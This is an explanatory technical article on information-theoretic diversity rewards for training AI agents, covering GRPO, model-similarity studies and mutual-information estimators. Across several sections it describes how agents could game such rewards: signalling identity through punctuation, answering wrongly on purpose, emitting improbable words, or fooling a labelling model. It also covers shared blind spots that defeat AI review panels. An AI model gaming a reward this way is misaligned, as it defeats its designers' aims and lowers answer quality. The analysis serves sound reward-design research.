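# Mutual information and divergence as training objectives for making AI agents differ

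## Why reward agents for being different, and the measures involved

A diversity objective is an extra term in the training of AI agents that rewards them for behaving differently from one another or penalizes them for behaving alike. Researchers have added such terms to the training of game-playing teams, of language models that write several solutions to one problem, and of panels of classifiers and AI judges. They often define the term using information theory, the branch of mathematics that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s to quantify uncertainty and communication. Mutual information and Kullback-Leibler divergence recur in this work. Mutual information measures how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

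### Policies, rewards and GRPO

An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word or piece of a word, so the policy also determines the probability of every complete answer. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-reward actions more probable. Someone has to write the reward, but they don't have to show the agent the right action.

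Many of the language-model experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a variant of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization. The older algorithm trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and compares each answer with that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and compares answers with each other. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to one question, a scorer gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each answer gets an "advantage":

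$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, describes sampling 16 answers per question and rewarding them by fixed rules that check the final result and the format. If 4 of the 16 are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The full objective also limits the size of each update and subtracts a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001 in DeepSeek's case, on the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference policy, which is an earlier snapshot of the model. The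 standard method therefore already includes a divergence, but uses it to discourage the model from becoming different from its earlier version.

Every correct answer in a group gets the same advantage, whatever method produced it. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that when all the answers are correct, or none are, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question (the divergence penalty aside). This causes a problem for diversity bonuses. If all 16 answers are correct and the reward is $1 + \varepsilon d_i$, where $d_i$ is how different answer $i$ is and $\varepsilon$ is a small weight, then $\varepsilon$ cancels in the division by the standard deviation. Even a tiny bonus therefore produces a full-sized update, so on easy questions the model trains on difference alone.

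### Three reasons to want difference

In the language-model experiments, the usual motive for rewarding difference is better search. If a model solves a problem on 10% of attempts, sixteen independent attempts contain at least one success 81% of the time, while sixteen copies of a single attempt still succeed only 10% of the time. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, and a model that keeps trying the same idea has a poor pass@k even if its average is respectable. Such a model also provides no training signal for GRPO on hard questions. *Generative AI mode collapse* describes how models tend to lose variety after training on human preferences, which can make this worse.

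Designers reward agents in a team for being different so that they divide the labour. Agents that share one network and one team reward can easily settle into the same behaviour, and a football team in which every player runs at the ball does badly, however well each one runs. The designer wants each agent to have a stable role rather than to behave unpredictably.

The remaining motive is to reduce the risk that all the agents fail in the same way. A second reviewer is useful because the two reviewers probably won't make the same mistake. *Scaling Sameness* (2026), an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, applies this to groups of AI agents. It explains that agents running on the same model, or on models with similar data and training, share blind spots, so adding more of them doesn't catch the flaw. To a supervisor, the result looks exactly like successful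 corroboration. Models' errors do correlate. However, the designer wants only the agents' mistakes to differ, and still wants them to agree whenever they are right. A general reward for difference would encourage them to differ in other ways too, including when they are right.

### How alike language models' answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar models' answers are when a question has no single right answer. They collected 26,000 open-ended queries from real users, chose 100 of them for testing, and examined 25 models in detail, with 50 answers per model to each query. A separate model turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow. Texts with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is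 1 if the arrows point the same way and about 0 if the answers have nothing in common.

The average similarity between different models' answers to the same query ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Within a single model, it exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to unrelated queries scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to each query and selected the 50 most similar to one another. These came from about eight different models on average. If the models had nothing in common, all 50 would have come from one model.

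A similarity of 0.1 is a weak baseline, because any two on-topic answers to one question share a subject, a vocabulary and a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used the original answers from 43 of the models to measure how similar two answers are when they respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs passed the 0.8 threshold that Jiang and colleagues had read as convergence. Unselected pairs on the same prompt passed it two to three times as often, so the effect is real but much smaller than the comparison with 0.1 suggested. The figure of eight models is also hard to interpret, because it falls between one model and the 22 or so expected if 50 answers were drawn at random from the pool.

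The paper's most prominent example is also disputed. Jiang and colleagues had reported that metaphors about time fall into two clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to, and in the original data rivers appeared in 90.2% of answers and weaving in 3.3%. This refutes the claim of two clusters, but it doesn't make the models look more varied.

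Neither study put the same questions to people. Time as a river is an ancient metaphor, and many people might have chosen it too. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) does compare models with people, using psychologists' creativity tests. Seven models from seven makers and 102 people recruited online did tasks such as listing unusual uses for a fork or a hammer. The models' individual answers were about as original as people's, but they were much more similar to one another. The mean distance between two respondents (1 minus the cosine similarity) was 0.459 for models and 0.738 for people. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word answers, to rule out shared phrasing, the gap narrowed to 0.708 against 0.850. Some of the online participants may have used chatbots, which would probably make people look more alike than they are, so the true gap could be wider. The study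 is better evidence than the Hivemind figures that models are more alike than people, although it covers only a few artificial tasks and models that are now old.

Newer models don't seem to have fixed it. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Wenger, compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, always pairing models from different companies with similar release dates. The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the unusual-uses task, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the 100 Hivemind queries. They took one answer per model per prompt and call the analysis preliminary, and the second decline is too small to support much of a conclusion. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to similar architectures, the same next-word training objective and overlapping fine-tuning procedures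 as causes. That is plausible, but these comparisons don't test it.

Asking for variety helps somewhat. Wenger and Kenett's most insistent prompt, which promised the model $200 for the top creativity score, raised the models' distance from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below that of people. *IDEAFix* (2026) likewise found that prompts can make single ideas more novel while models from different providers still converge. The most instructive result for reward design comes from Schaeffer and colleagues, who told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. A measure of how many independent directions the embeddings spread over nearly tripled, from 43.7 to 120.2, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a change they could not distinguish from chance. Training a model on the embedding measure might therefore greatly improve its score without producing new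 ideas.

### The four measures

Entropy is the average uncertainty of a random quantity. If $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $P(x)$, its entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)$$

in bits if the logarithm has base 2, and in nats if it is the natural logarithm. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a coin that always lands heads has 0. Raising the base of the logarithm to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options, which is how Schaeffer and colleagues counted metaphors and ideas. Among their own newer models' answers that committed to a single metaphor for time, the effective number was 1.86, because 85.1% of those answers used the river and the rest scattered.

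Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes. It is the average, under $P$, of the log-ratio of their probabilities:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is zero when the two distributions are equal and has no upper limit. It is infinite if $P$ sometimes produces an outcome that $Q$ never does. It also depends on the order of the two distributions.

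Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both difficulties by comparing each distribution with their mixture. For $n$ agents with output distributions $P_1, \dots, P_n$ and equal weights, the mixture is $M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i P_i$, and

$$JSD = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{KL}(P_i\,\|\,M) = H(M) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(P_i)$$

The second form, the uncertainty of the group as a whole minus the average uncertainty of its members, is easier to understand. It can't exceed $\log n$.

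Mutual information concerns two random quantities $X$ and $Y$ that occur together:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)} = H(X) - H(X\,|\,Y)$$

Here $H(X\,|\,Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. The sum is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ and the one they would have if they were independent, so it is zero only when they are independent.

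Now take two agents and a yes/no question. Agent 1 answers yes with probability 0.9 and agent 2 with probability 0.5, so their mixture answers yes with probability 0.7. The entropies are 0.469 bits for agent 1, 1 bit for agent 2 and 0.881 bits for the mixture, which gives

$$JSD = 0.881 - \frac{0.469 + 1}{2} = 0.147 \text{ bits}$$

The KL divergence, by contrast, is 0.531 bits from agent 1 to agent 2 and 0.737 bits the other way round.

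The 0.147 bits is also the mutual information between which agent is acting and what it does, called identity information. If a fair coin picks one of the agents and a listener hears one answer without knowing which agent was picked, that answer removes, on average, 0.147 of the listener's 1 bit of uncertainty about which agent gave it. The listener's best strategy is to guess agent 1 after a yes and agent 2 after a no, which is right 70% of the time, compared with 50% without hearing the answer. Two copies of agent 2 would give different answers half the time, but their Jensen-Shannon divergence would be zero because an answer gives no information about which copy produced it.

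For any reward built from these measures, it matters what behavior it rewards, how the training code computes it, and how agents can game it by raising the score without producing the difference the designers wanted. The reward in the example favors answers that reveal which agent gave them, and an agent can achieve that by being perfectly predictable. With two possible answers, the code only has to compute a short sum. It can't sum over every possible page of text, so it has to estimate from samples or rely on another network's prediction, and any error in the estimate becomes part of the reward. If the measure covers the whole reply, agents can game it through punctuation. When agent 1 ends every reply with a full stop and agent 2 with an exclamation mark, identity information rises to its maximum of 1 bit, even though their answers to the question haven't changed.

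The reward can also oppose the behaviour the designers want. Suppose the correct answer is always yes. If agent 2 improves until it matches agent 1, the divergence falls from 0.147 bits to zero. If it gets worse and answers no every time, the divergence rises to 0.758 bits. With enough weight on the divergence, training will push agent 2 towards being wrong every time.

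## Four quantities that could be rewarded, and what each asks for

"Be different from the consensus" can be written as at least four different formulas. A designer can reward agents for acting in ways that reveal which of them is acting, or penalise them when one agent's answers predict another's. The designer can also penalise only the predictability that the correct answer doesn't explain, or reward an agent for moving away from a fixed reference model. These formulas measure different things, so the same pair of agents can get the maximum on one and zero on another.

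### Identity information

Here the consensus is the average of the agents' output distributions. Pick one of $n$ agents at random, call it $K$, and let it produce an output $X$. Agent $k$ produces output $x$ with probability $P_k(x)$, so the pair $(k, x)$ has probability $P_k(x)/n$, and $x$ has probability $M(x)$ overall, where $M$ is the mixture of all the agents. Putting these into the definition of mutual information gives

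$$I(K;X) = \sum_{k}\sum_x \frac{P_k(x)}{n}\log\frac{P_k(x)/n}{M(x)/n} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} D_{KL}(P_k\,\|\,M)$$

The right-hand side is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is at most $\log n$ because the mixture includes every agent, so $M(x)$ is always at least $P_k(x)/n$ and the ratio inside the logarithm is never more than $n$.

In *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained football and StarCraft teams on this quantity, using an agent's whole sequence of observations and actions as $X$. It suits teams because it rewards agents when each has a recognisable role.

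It suits text much less well, because punctuation alone can earn the maximum reward. The two agents that end their replies with a full stop and an exclamation mark, respectively, never write the same text, so $M(x)$ is half of $P_k(x)$ for every text that agent $k$ writes, and every log-ratio is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. Solving every problem by different methods wouldn't raise their score, so once the punctuation differs, the reward doesn't encourage further differences. Eight agents could each add a different number of full stops, from zero to seven, and earn the maximum of 3 bits.

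Robotics researchers met the same problem in unsupervised skill discovery. In this kind of training, an agent receives a random number (its "skill") at the start of each attempt, and the reward is the mutual information between the skill and the states that the agent visits. There is no task. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) points out that an agent can fully maximise such objectives with small differences in where it ends up, provided that different skills end in even marginally different states. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, trace this to an invariance under relabelling:

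$$I(S;Z) = I(f(S);Z)$$

for states $S$, skills $Z$ and any invertible function $f$. You can rename the states, or stretch and shrink the space they lie in, and the mutual information stays the same as long as distinct states remain distinct. In a simulated pushing task, a robot arm trained this way learned to move its own gripper around and ignored the object it could have pushed.

*Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives a smaller example, in which an agent walks from the top left of a five-by-five grid to the bottom right. Two policies stay close to the diagonal and a third follows the edge. Most people would call the two diagonal routes similar, but the KL divergence between them is infinite and one version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum of $\log 2$. Comparing a diagonal route with the edge route gives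 the same two values. The paper also describes a football team with an idle player far from the ball. If that player starts taking random actions, measures that compare actions can give a high diversity score although the team's play hasn't changed.

### Choosing what to measure

One remedy for the full stop is to compute identity information on the final answer alone. The data processing inequality explains why this works. Let $f(X)$ be anything that the code computes from the output $X$, such as the extracted answer. Since $f(X)$ adds nothing to $X$ itself, the chain rule for mutual information gives

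$$I(K;X) = I(K;f(X)) + I(K;X\,|\,f(X)) \geq I(K;f(X))$$

The last term can't be negative, so applying $f$ to an output never adds information about which agent produced it, and may remove some. If $f$ keeps only the answer, the full-stop pair's score drops from 1 bit to zero. The agents can't raise their score through differences that $f$ discards.

Choosing $f$ is then the difficult part. Suppose the agents work on mathematics problems with a single correct answer, and $f$ extracts that answer. If every agent is always right, their identity information is zero, however different their methods, and it can only rise if at least one agent sometimes gets the answer wrong. A designer who wants different methods needs an $f$ that turns a written solution into a label for its method. No simple rule does that. Another language model might, but agents can then look for wording that it mislabels as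 a new method. An $f$ that only deletes punctuation can also be gamed, because an agent can mark its identity with a greeting or an unusual spelling. The inequality guarantees that the full text scores at least as high as the extracted method, but agents with identical methods can still have a full-text score of 1 bit.

Another remedy is to reward how far apart the behaviours are, as well as whether an observer can tell them apart. In Fu and colleagues' grid, a measure based on the distance between visited squares gives 5.7 between the two diagonal routes and 11.3 between a diagonal route and the edge route, which matches intuition. But somebody has to choose the distance measure. Park and colleagues object to straight-line distance because it treats the robot's joints and the object alike, so the robot can cover a long distance by waving its arm. They trained a distance function that gives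 larger values to changes the robot's current skills rarely produce, and their robot learned to push the object. Text has no natural distance measure. Embedding distance is an obvious candidate, but Schaeffer and colleagues' startling-poet prompt spread the embeddings much more widely without a clear increase in ideas.

### A penalty on output dependence

A designer who worries about shared failures might instead penalise output dependence, which is the mutual information $I(X_1;X_2)$ between two agents' answers, $X_1$ and $X_2$, to the same question. The randomness now comes from the question, which is drawn from a large set. Two copies that each answer yes to half the questions have a dependence of 1 bit, so they are penalised. An agent that always contradicts its partner gets the same penalty, because a yes from one agent still reveals the other's answer. If one agent always says yes and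 the other always says no, they disagree on every question but receive no penalty, because neither answer ever varies.

| Two agents answering yes/no questions | Questions they disagree on | Identity information | Output dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, each saying yes to half the questions | 0% | 0 | 1 bit |
| The same, but one always contradicts the other | 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| One always says yes, the other always no | 100% | 1 bit | 0 |
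| Each tosses its own coin | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The identity information in the table is computed for each question and then averaged. If the answers from all questions were pooled first, the contradicting pair would score zero instead of 1 bit, because each agent says yes half the time overall.

Penalising output dependence therefore rewards independence rather than disagreement, and an agent can always achieve independence by giving the same answer to every question.

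### Rewarding dependence to help coordination

Some teams need the dependence that this penalty would remove. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for that dependence in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Five agents played games in which apples earn points but selfish play ruins the supply. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and in Harvest, they stop growing back if the agents pick them too quickly.

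Some of the agents earned a bonus for influencing others. To compute it, the code takes agent $j$'s distribution of actions after agent $k$'s actual action. It then works out what $j$ would have done after other actions that $k$ might have taken, and averages these distributions. The social influence reward is the KL divergence of the actual distribution from that average:

$$c^k = D_{KL}\big(p(a^j\,|\,a^k,s)\,\|\,p(a^j\,|\,s)\big)$$

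where $s$ is the situation. With more than two agents, the code adds up $k$'s influence on each of the others. The formula is the one for identity information with $k$'s action in place of the agent's identity, so its average over $k$'s actions is the mutual information between the two agents' actions.

In both games, agents with this bonus earned a higher total score than either ordinary agents or agents that could see each other's actions but got no bonus. In one Cleanup run, the influencer moved only when going after an apple, so another agent could treat its movement as a signal of apples out of view. In a separate test, an agent could open a box to free a trapped partner or keep eating apples. It opened the box in 88% of runs with the bonus and never without it.

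Opening a box and blocking a doorway can both have a large influence, and mutual information doesn't distinguish between them. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that one agent may influence another in a non-cooperative way. Their main results use the best settings from a search and exclude Harvest runs in which an agent never learned to collect apples, because having one fewer competitor inflates the group's score. The experiments are good evidence that dependence can help a team coordinate, but the benefit depended on the games and on tuning the weight of the bonus.

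### Accurate agents have to agree

On questions with a correct answer, reducing the dependence between agents' outputs conflicts with accuracy. For example, two agents might each answer 90% of a set of yes/no questions correctly, where the correct answer is yes for half the questions and each agent errs equally often on both halves. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 20% of the questions and agree on at least 80%. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) derives a general lower bound on how often two observers are both right or both wrong, which is also 80% here.

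With balanced questions and symmetric errors, each agent says yes half the time. If they agree with probability $a$, then yes-yes and no-no each have probability $a/2$, and the two ways of disagreeing have $(1-a)/2$ each. The output dependence is then

$$I(X_1;X_2) = 1 - h(a), \qquad h(a) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

At $a = 0.8$ the entropy $h(a)$ is 0.722 bits, so the dependence is at least $1 - 0.722 = 0.278$ bits, and more agreement raises this minimum. The dependence is zero only when the agents agree on exactly half the questions. Two agents with the same accuracy $p$ agree on at least $2p - 1$ of the questions, so their dependence can be zero only if $p$ is at most 75%. If one agent stays at 90%, the other has to fall to 60% or lower.

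The minimum mutual information between two agents rises quickly with their accuracy, to 0.531 bits at 95% and 0.859 bits at 99%. Two perfect agents are penalized for the full 1 bit, the same as two copies that share all their mistakes.

The penalty still helps at first, because it favors agents that make different mistakes. With accuracy held at 90%, two agents that make the same mistakes have a dependence of 1 bit, and two that never make the same mistake have a dependence of 0.278 bits. To go below 0.278 bits, the agents must get more questions wrong. Whether training goes that far depends on how much the designer rewards correct answers.

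*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) uses a similar penalty to choose models rather than to train them. The study turned medical exam questions into 8,366 yes/no items and assembled panels from 12 language models. One rule added the model that best balanced high accuracy with low dependence between its outputs and those of the models already chosen. Its third pick was GPT-4.1-nano, which was right 66.8% of the time and ranked 11th of the 12. A second rule, which measured how much new information each model added about the correct answer, instead picked Qwen3-235b, which was right 77.4% of the time. On general-knowledge questions, the first rule again picked GPT-4.1-nano third, although it ranked 12th of 13 models there.

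The dependence penalty made the panels only slightly less accurate. On the medical questions, panels chosen with it levelled off at an error rate of around 17.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models and 16.3% for five models chosen by the new-information rule. Unlike selection, however, training can make the models themselves worse.

### Dependence given the truth

To avoid penalising agents for being right, the designer can penalise $I(X_1;X_2\,|\,Y)$, where $Y$ is the correct answer. The designer computes it by grouping the questions by correct answer, measuring the mutual information within each group, and averaging the results, weighted by group size. Two perfect agents always give the same answer within a group, so their answers don't vary there and the penalty is zero.

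Rame and Cord (2021) make this argument in *DICE* for groups of image classifiers, which they want "to predict the same thing, but for different reasons". Networks that recognise the same classes have to share information about the class, so a penalty on everything they share removes information they need. A penalty on what they share given the class instead targets other shared information, such as a background detail that misleads them all.

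Turkmen and colleagues' analysis connects the two kinds of dependence. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ record whether each agent is wrong, and the pattern of errors doesn't depend on the correct answer, then the new information that a second agent provides about the truth is

$$I(Y;X_2\,|\,X_1) = I(Y;X_2) - I(X_1;X_2) + I(E_1;E_2)$$

Under that assumption, the last term equals dependence given the truth. For two agents that are each right 90% of the time, the formula gives:

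| How the mistakes relate | Output dependence | Dependence given the truth | New information from the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same mistakes | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0 |
| Independent mistakes | 0.320 bits | 0 | 0.211 bits |
| Never the same mistake | 0.278 bits | 0.016 bits | 0.269 bits |

Penalising dependence given the truth correctly singles out the pair with shared mistakes. But it ranks independent mistakes above mistakes that never coincide, although the latter pair provides more information together. This is because mutual information is positive for any departure from independence, including the helpful kind where one agent's mistake makes the other's less likely. Geirhos and colleagues' error consistency keeps the sign of the dependence. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the actual agreement and divides by the largest possible excess, which gives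 1, 0 and −0.11 for the three rows. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that this formula divides by zero for two perfect agents.

Agents can make the same errors even when their answers are independent given the truth. For example, two agents that always say yes are both wrong on every question whose answer is no, but their dependence given the truth is zero because their answers never vary. A penalty on this dependence therefore has to be combined with a reward for accuracy.

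Measuring dependence given the truth also requires correct labels. Consider two agents that agree on every question and say yes to half of them. They may both be always right, or they may both be wrong on the same 10% of questions. Their outputs look the same either way, but dependence given the truth is zero if they are always right and 0.469 bits if they share mistakes. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves more generally that no statistic of the outputs can distinguish a right consensus from a wrong one.

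Models agree on wrong answers often enough for this to matter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. It reports substantially higher correlation for models from the same developer and for accurate models, so better models may not solve the problem.

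These studies had an answer key. Designers often have one for training problems in mathematics and programming, so they can compute the penalty there, but not for the new questions people will give the agents. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) has the same limitation with a related quantity, how widely a model's wrong answers scatter. That quantity is defined in terms of the correct answer, so nobody can estimate it at the time of use.

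### KL divergence from a fixed reference

The consensus can also be a fixed reference model $Q$, such as a snapshot from before training, with $D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ as the reward for an agent with policy $P$. This resembles the identity-information formula, but $Q$ doesn't include the agent and stays fixed as the agent changes, so the reward has no general upper limit. If the reference answers yes with probability 0.9, an agent that always answers no earns $\log_2(1/0.1) \approx 3.3$ bits. If the reference answers yes with probability 0.999, the same agent earns about 10 bits. The reward for contradicting the reference is therefore greatest where the reference is most confident, and a good model is often right in those cases.

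Long texts make this much worse. The agent gets the most reward by always producing whatever is least likely under the reference. A text of 100 words that each have a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the reference earns about 997 bits, and a similar text twice as long earns twice as much. Random words would score very well. Standard GRPO subtracts a penalty of the same form, so a bonus for diverging from the reference directly counteracts it.

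*Information Competing Process for Learning Diversified Representations* (2019), which trains a network's internal representations, maximises a Jensen-Shannon divergence instead of a KL divergence because a KL divergence can grow without limit. Using the Jensen-Shannon divergence between a language-model agent and a reference would cap the reward at 1 bit, but the agent could again earn all of it by writing a full stop that the reference never writes.

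A reward for diverging from a fixed reference, capped or not, doesn't make agents differ from one another. Two agents can both produce the same text, improbable under the reference, and get the full reward with an identity information of zero.

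## Estimating divergence and mutual information from samples

The formulas for identity information and output dependence sum over every possible output. With yes/no answers, the training code can estimate these sums by asking the agents many questions, counting how often each pair of answers occurs, and using those frequencies as the probabilities. This "plug-in" estimate tends to be slightly too high because chance imbalances look like dependence. For two independent agents that answer 100 yes/no questions, the average excess is about 0.007 bits. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), which measures dependence between variables with few values, typically subtracts a standard correction for this bias.

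Counting fails for long texts because the same text almost never occurs twice. Suppose the code collects 1,000 pairs of essays, all different. Each pair has a frequency of 1/1,000, and so does each essay, so the plug-in estimate is $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits, even if the essays in each pair are unrelated. Identity information is overestimated for the same reason. If no text occurs twice, each text in the sample has only one author, so two identical agents score the maximum of 1 bit.

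### Using the agents' own probabilities

A language model's probability for a text is the product of the probabilities of its successive words. If the code can read these probabilities for all $n$ agents, it can estimate identity information without counting. It samples a text $x$ from agent $k$, computes the probability of $x$ under every agent, and averages these probabilities to get the mixture $M(x)$. The average of $\log(P_k(x)/M(x))$ over many texts is an unbiased estimate of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. UpSkill, described in a later section, uses an exact mixture of this kind.

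The earlier pair of agents say yes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5. Agent 1 scores $\log_2(0.9/0.7) = 0.36$ bits for a yes and $-1.58$ bits for a no. The average score over both agents and both answers is 0.147 bits, the same value computed before.

Output dependence is harder to estimate, even with access to the probabilities. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) gives bounds for when $p(y\,|\,x)$ is known but the overall probability $p(y)$ is not. The method takes $K$ sampled pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and approximates $p(y_i)$ by averaging $p(y_i\,|\,x_j)$ over the sample. Including $x_i$ in the average gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and leaving it out gives an upper bound. This works when $x$ is a question and $y$ is a model's reply. But output dependence relates two replies, and each agent writes its reply without seeing the other's,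 so neither model supplies the probability of one reply given the other.

A separate language model can be used to estimate the mutual information between two replies by scoring one with and without the other in its context. The estimate then depends on which model does the scoring. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) used a separate model to score summaries by small language models, and found that switching between three scorers shifted the mutual information curves by a fixed amount. GRPO would cancel a constant shift when it subtracts the group's mean reward, but not a shift that varies between texts. *PromptNCE* (2026) prompts language models to state the probabilities, which doesn't require access to the model's internals but makes the estimate depend on how well the model judges probabilities.

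### A classifier that guesses the agent

When the code can't read the probabilities, it can train a classifier $q(k\,|\,x)$ that looks at an output and gives a probability for each agent having produced it. David Barber and Felix Agakov showed in 2003 how to turn such a guess into a lower bound:

$$I(K;X) \geq H(K) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(K\,|\,X)]$$

The two sides of the bound differ by the average KL divergence of the true probabilities from the classifier's, which can't be negative. Poole and colleagues point out that the entropy $H$ is unknown for most variables, which leaves the value of the bound unknown too. Here the designer picks one of $n$ agents uniformly at random, so $H(K) = \log n$. Agent $k$'s reward for an output $x$ is $\log n + \log q(k\,|\,x)$, which is positive when the classifier gives that agent a probability above $1/n$.

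The bound depends on the classifier's confidence as well as its accuracy. With the same two agents, the best guess is right 70% of the time. A classifier that outputs the true probabilities gives the full 0.147 bits. One that makes the same guesses but always assigns them 70% probability gives 0.119 bits, and one that always assigns them 95% gives −0.348 bits. The agents' behaviour is the same in all three cases. The code should also evaluate the classifier on fresh outputs, because one that has memorised its training texts will look perfect on them.

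### Critics for pairs of outputs

To estimate the dependence between two long outputs, researchers often train a critic, a network $f(x,y)$ that scores a pair. Real pairs are two replies to the same question, and shuffled pairs combine replies to different questions. The Mutual Information Neural Estimator (MINE) trains the critic to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[f(x,y)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{f(x,y)}\big]$$

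With exact averages, this is a lower bound on the mutual information for any critic. In practice the code averages $e^{f}$ over a finite sample, and the logarithm of a sample average tends to be too low. Subtracting it tends to make the result too high, so Poole and colleagues conclude that MINE's estimates are neither an upper nor a lower bound. A variant called NWJ, after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, drops the logarithm and is a valid bound. However, *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) notes that the variance of NWJ's estimates grows exponentially with the true mutual information, even with the best possible critic.

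InfoNCE is more stable. It takes $K$ real pairs and tests how well the critic picks out each $x$'s partner from the $K$ candidates:

$$I(X;Y) \geq \log K + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}}\right]$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the critic's score for $x_i$ paired with $y_j$. The numerator is also one of the terms in the sum below it, so the fraction can't exceed 1 and the estimate can't exceed $\log K$. With 128 pairs, the limit is 7 bits. Once the critic can match all 128, further dependence doesn't change the estimate. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) reports that, as a result, networks that learn to describe images by maximising such bounds often capture only a few of the things two images share, because those are enough to tell real pairs from random ones.

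### The ln N limit

A better critic can't remove this ceiling. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proves that if a method computes a lower bound on $D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ from $N$ samples of $Q$, and the bound is valid 99% of the time whatever the distributions, then the bound is below $\ln N$ nats at least 96% of the time, even if the method has full access to $P$.

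The proof constructs a distribution that we can't rule out from the samples. Let $\tilde{Q}$ draw from $P$ with probability $1/N$ and from $Q$ otherwise. Then $\tilde{Q}(x)$ is at least $P(x)/N$ for every $x$, so the divergence of $P$ from $\tilde{Q}$ is at most $\ln N$. But $N$ samples from $\tilde{Q}$ have at least a one-in-four chance of containing no draw from $P$, in which case they are distributed exactly like samples from $Q$. A method that is reliable for $\tilde{Q}$ has to return at most $\ln N$ on such samples, so it must usually do the same when the samples come from $Q$, even if the divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is a thousand nats.

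Mutual information is the KL divergence of real pairs from shuffled ones, so the limit applies to critics. Ozair and colleagues give a version for methods that have $n$ samples of each kind, again with a ceiling of $\ln n$. Certifying 10 nats this way takes at least $e^{10}$ samples, or about 22,000, and certifying 20 nats takes at least 485 million. McAllester and Stratos also prove a looser limit, $2\ln N + 5$, for every method of bounding mutual information from $N$ sampled pairs, including those that don't compare real pairs with shuffled ones. This limit would allow 20 nats from about 1,800 samples, but 100 nats would still need more than $10^{20}$.

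These limits apply to guarantees that hold for every distribution. An estimator without a guarantee can do better, and McAllester and Stratos propose one that trains two models to predict $X$, one with $Y$ in view and one without. The difference between their average log-losses estimates the mutual information. It isn't a bound in either direction, because each model's loss may be too high. They compared it with critics on artificial data whose mutual information they could calculate, using 128 samples per training step:

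| True mutual information (nats) | MINE | InfoNCE | Difference of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

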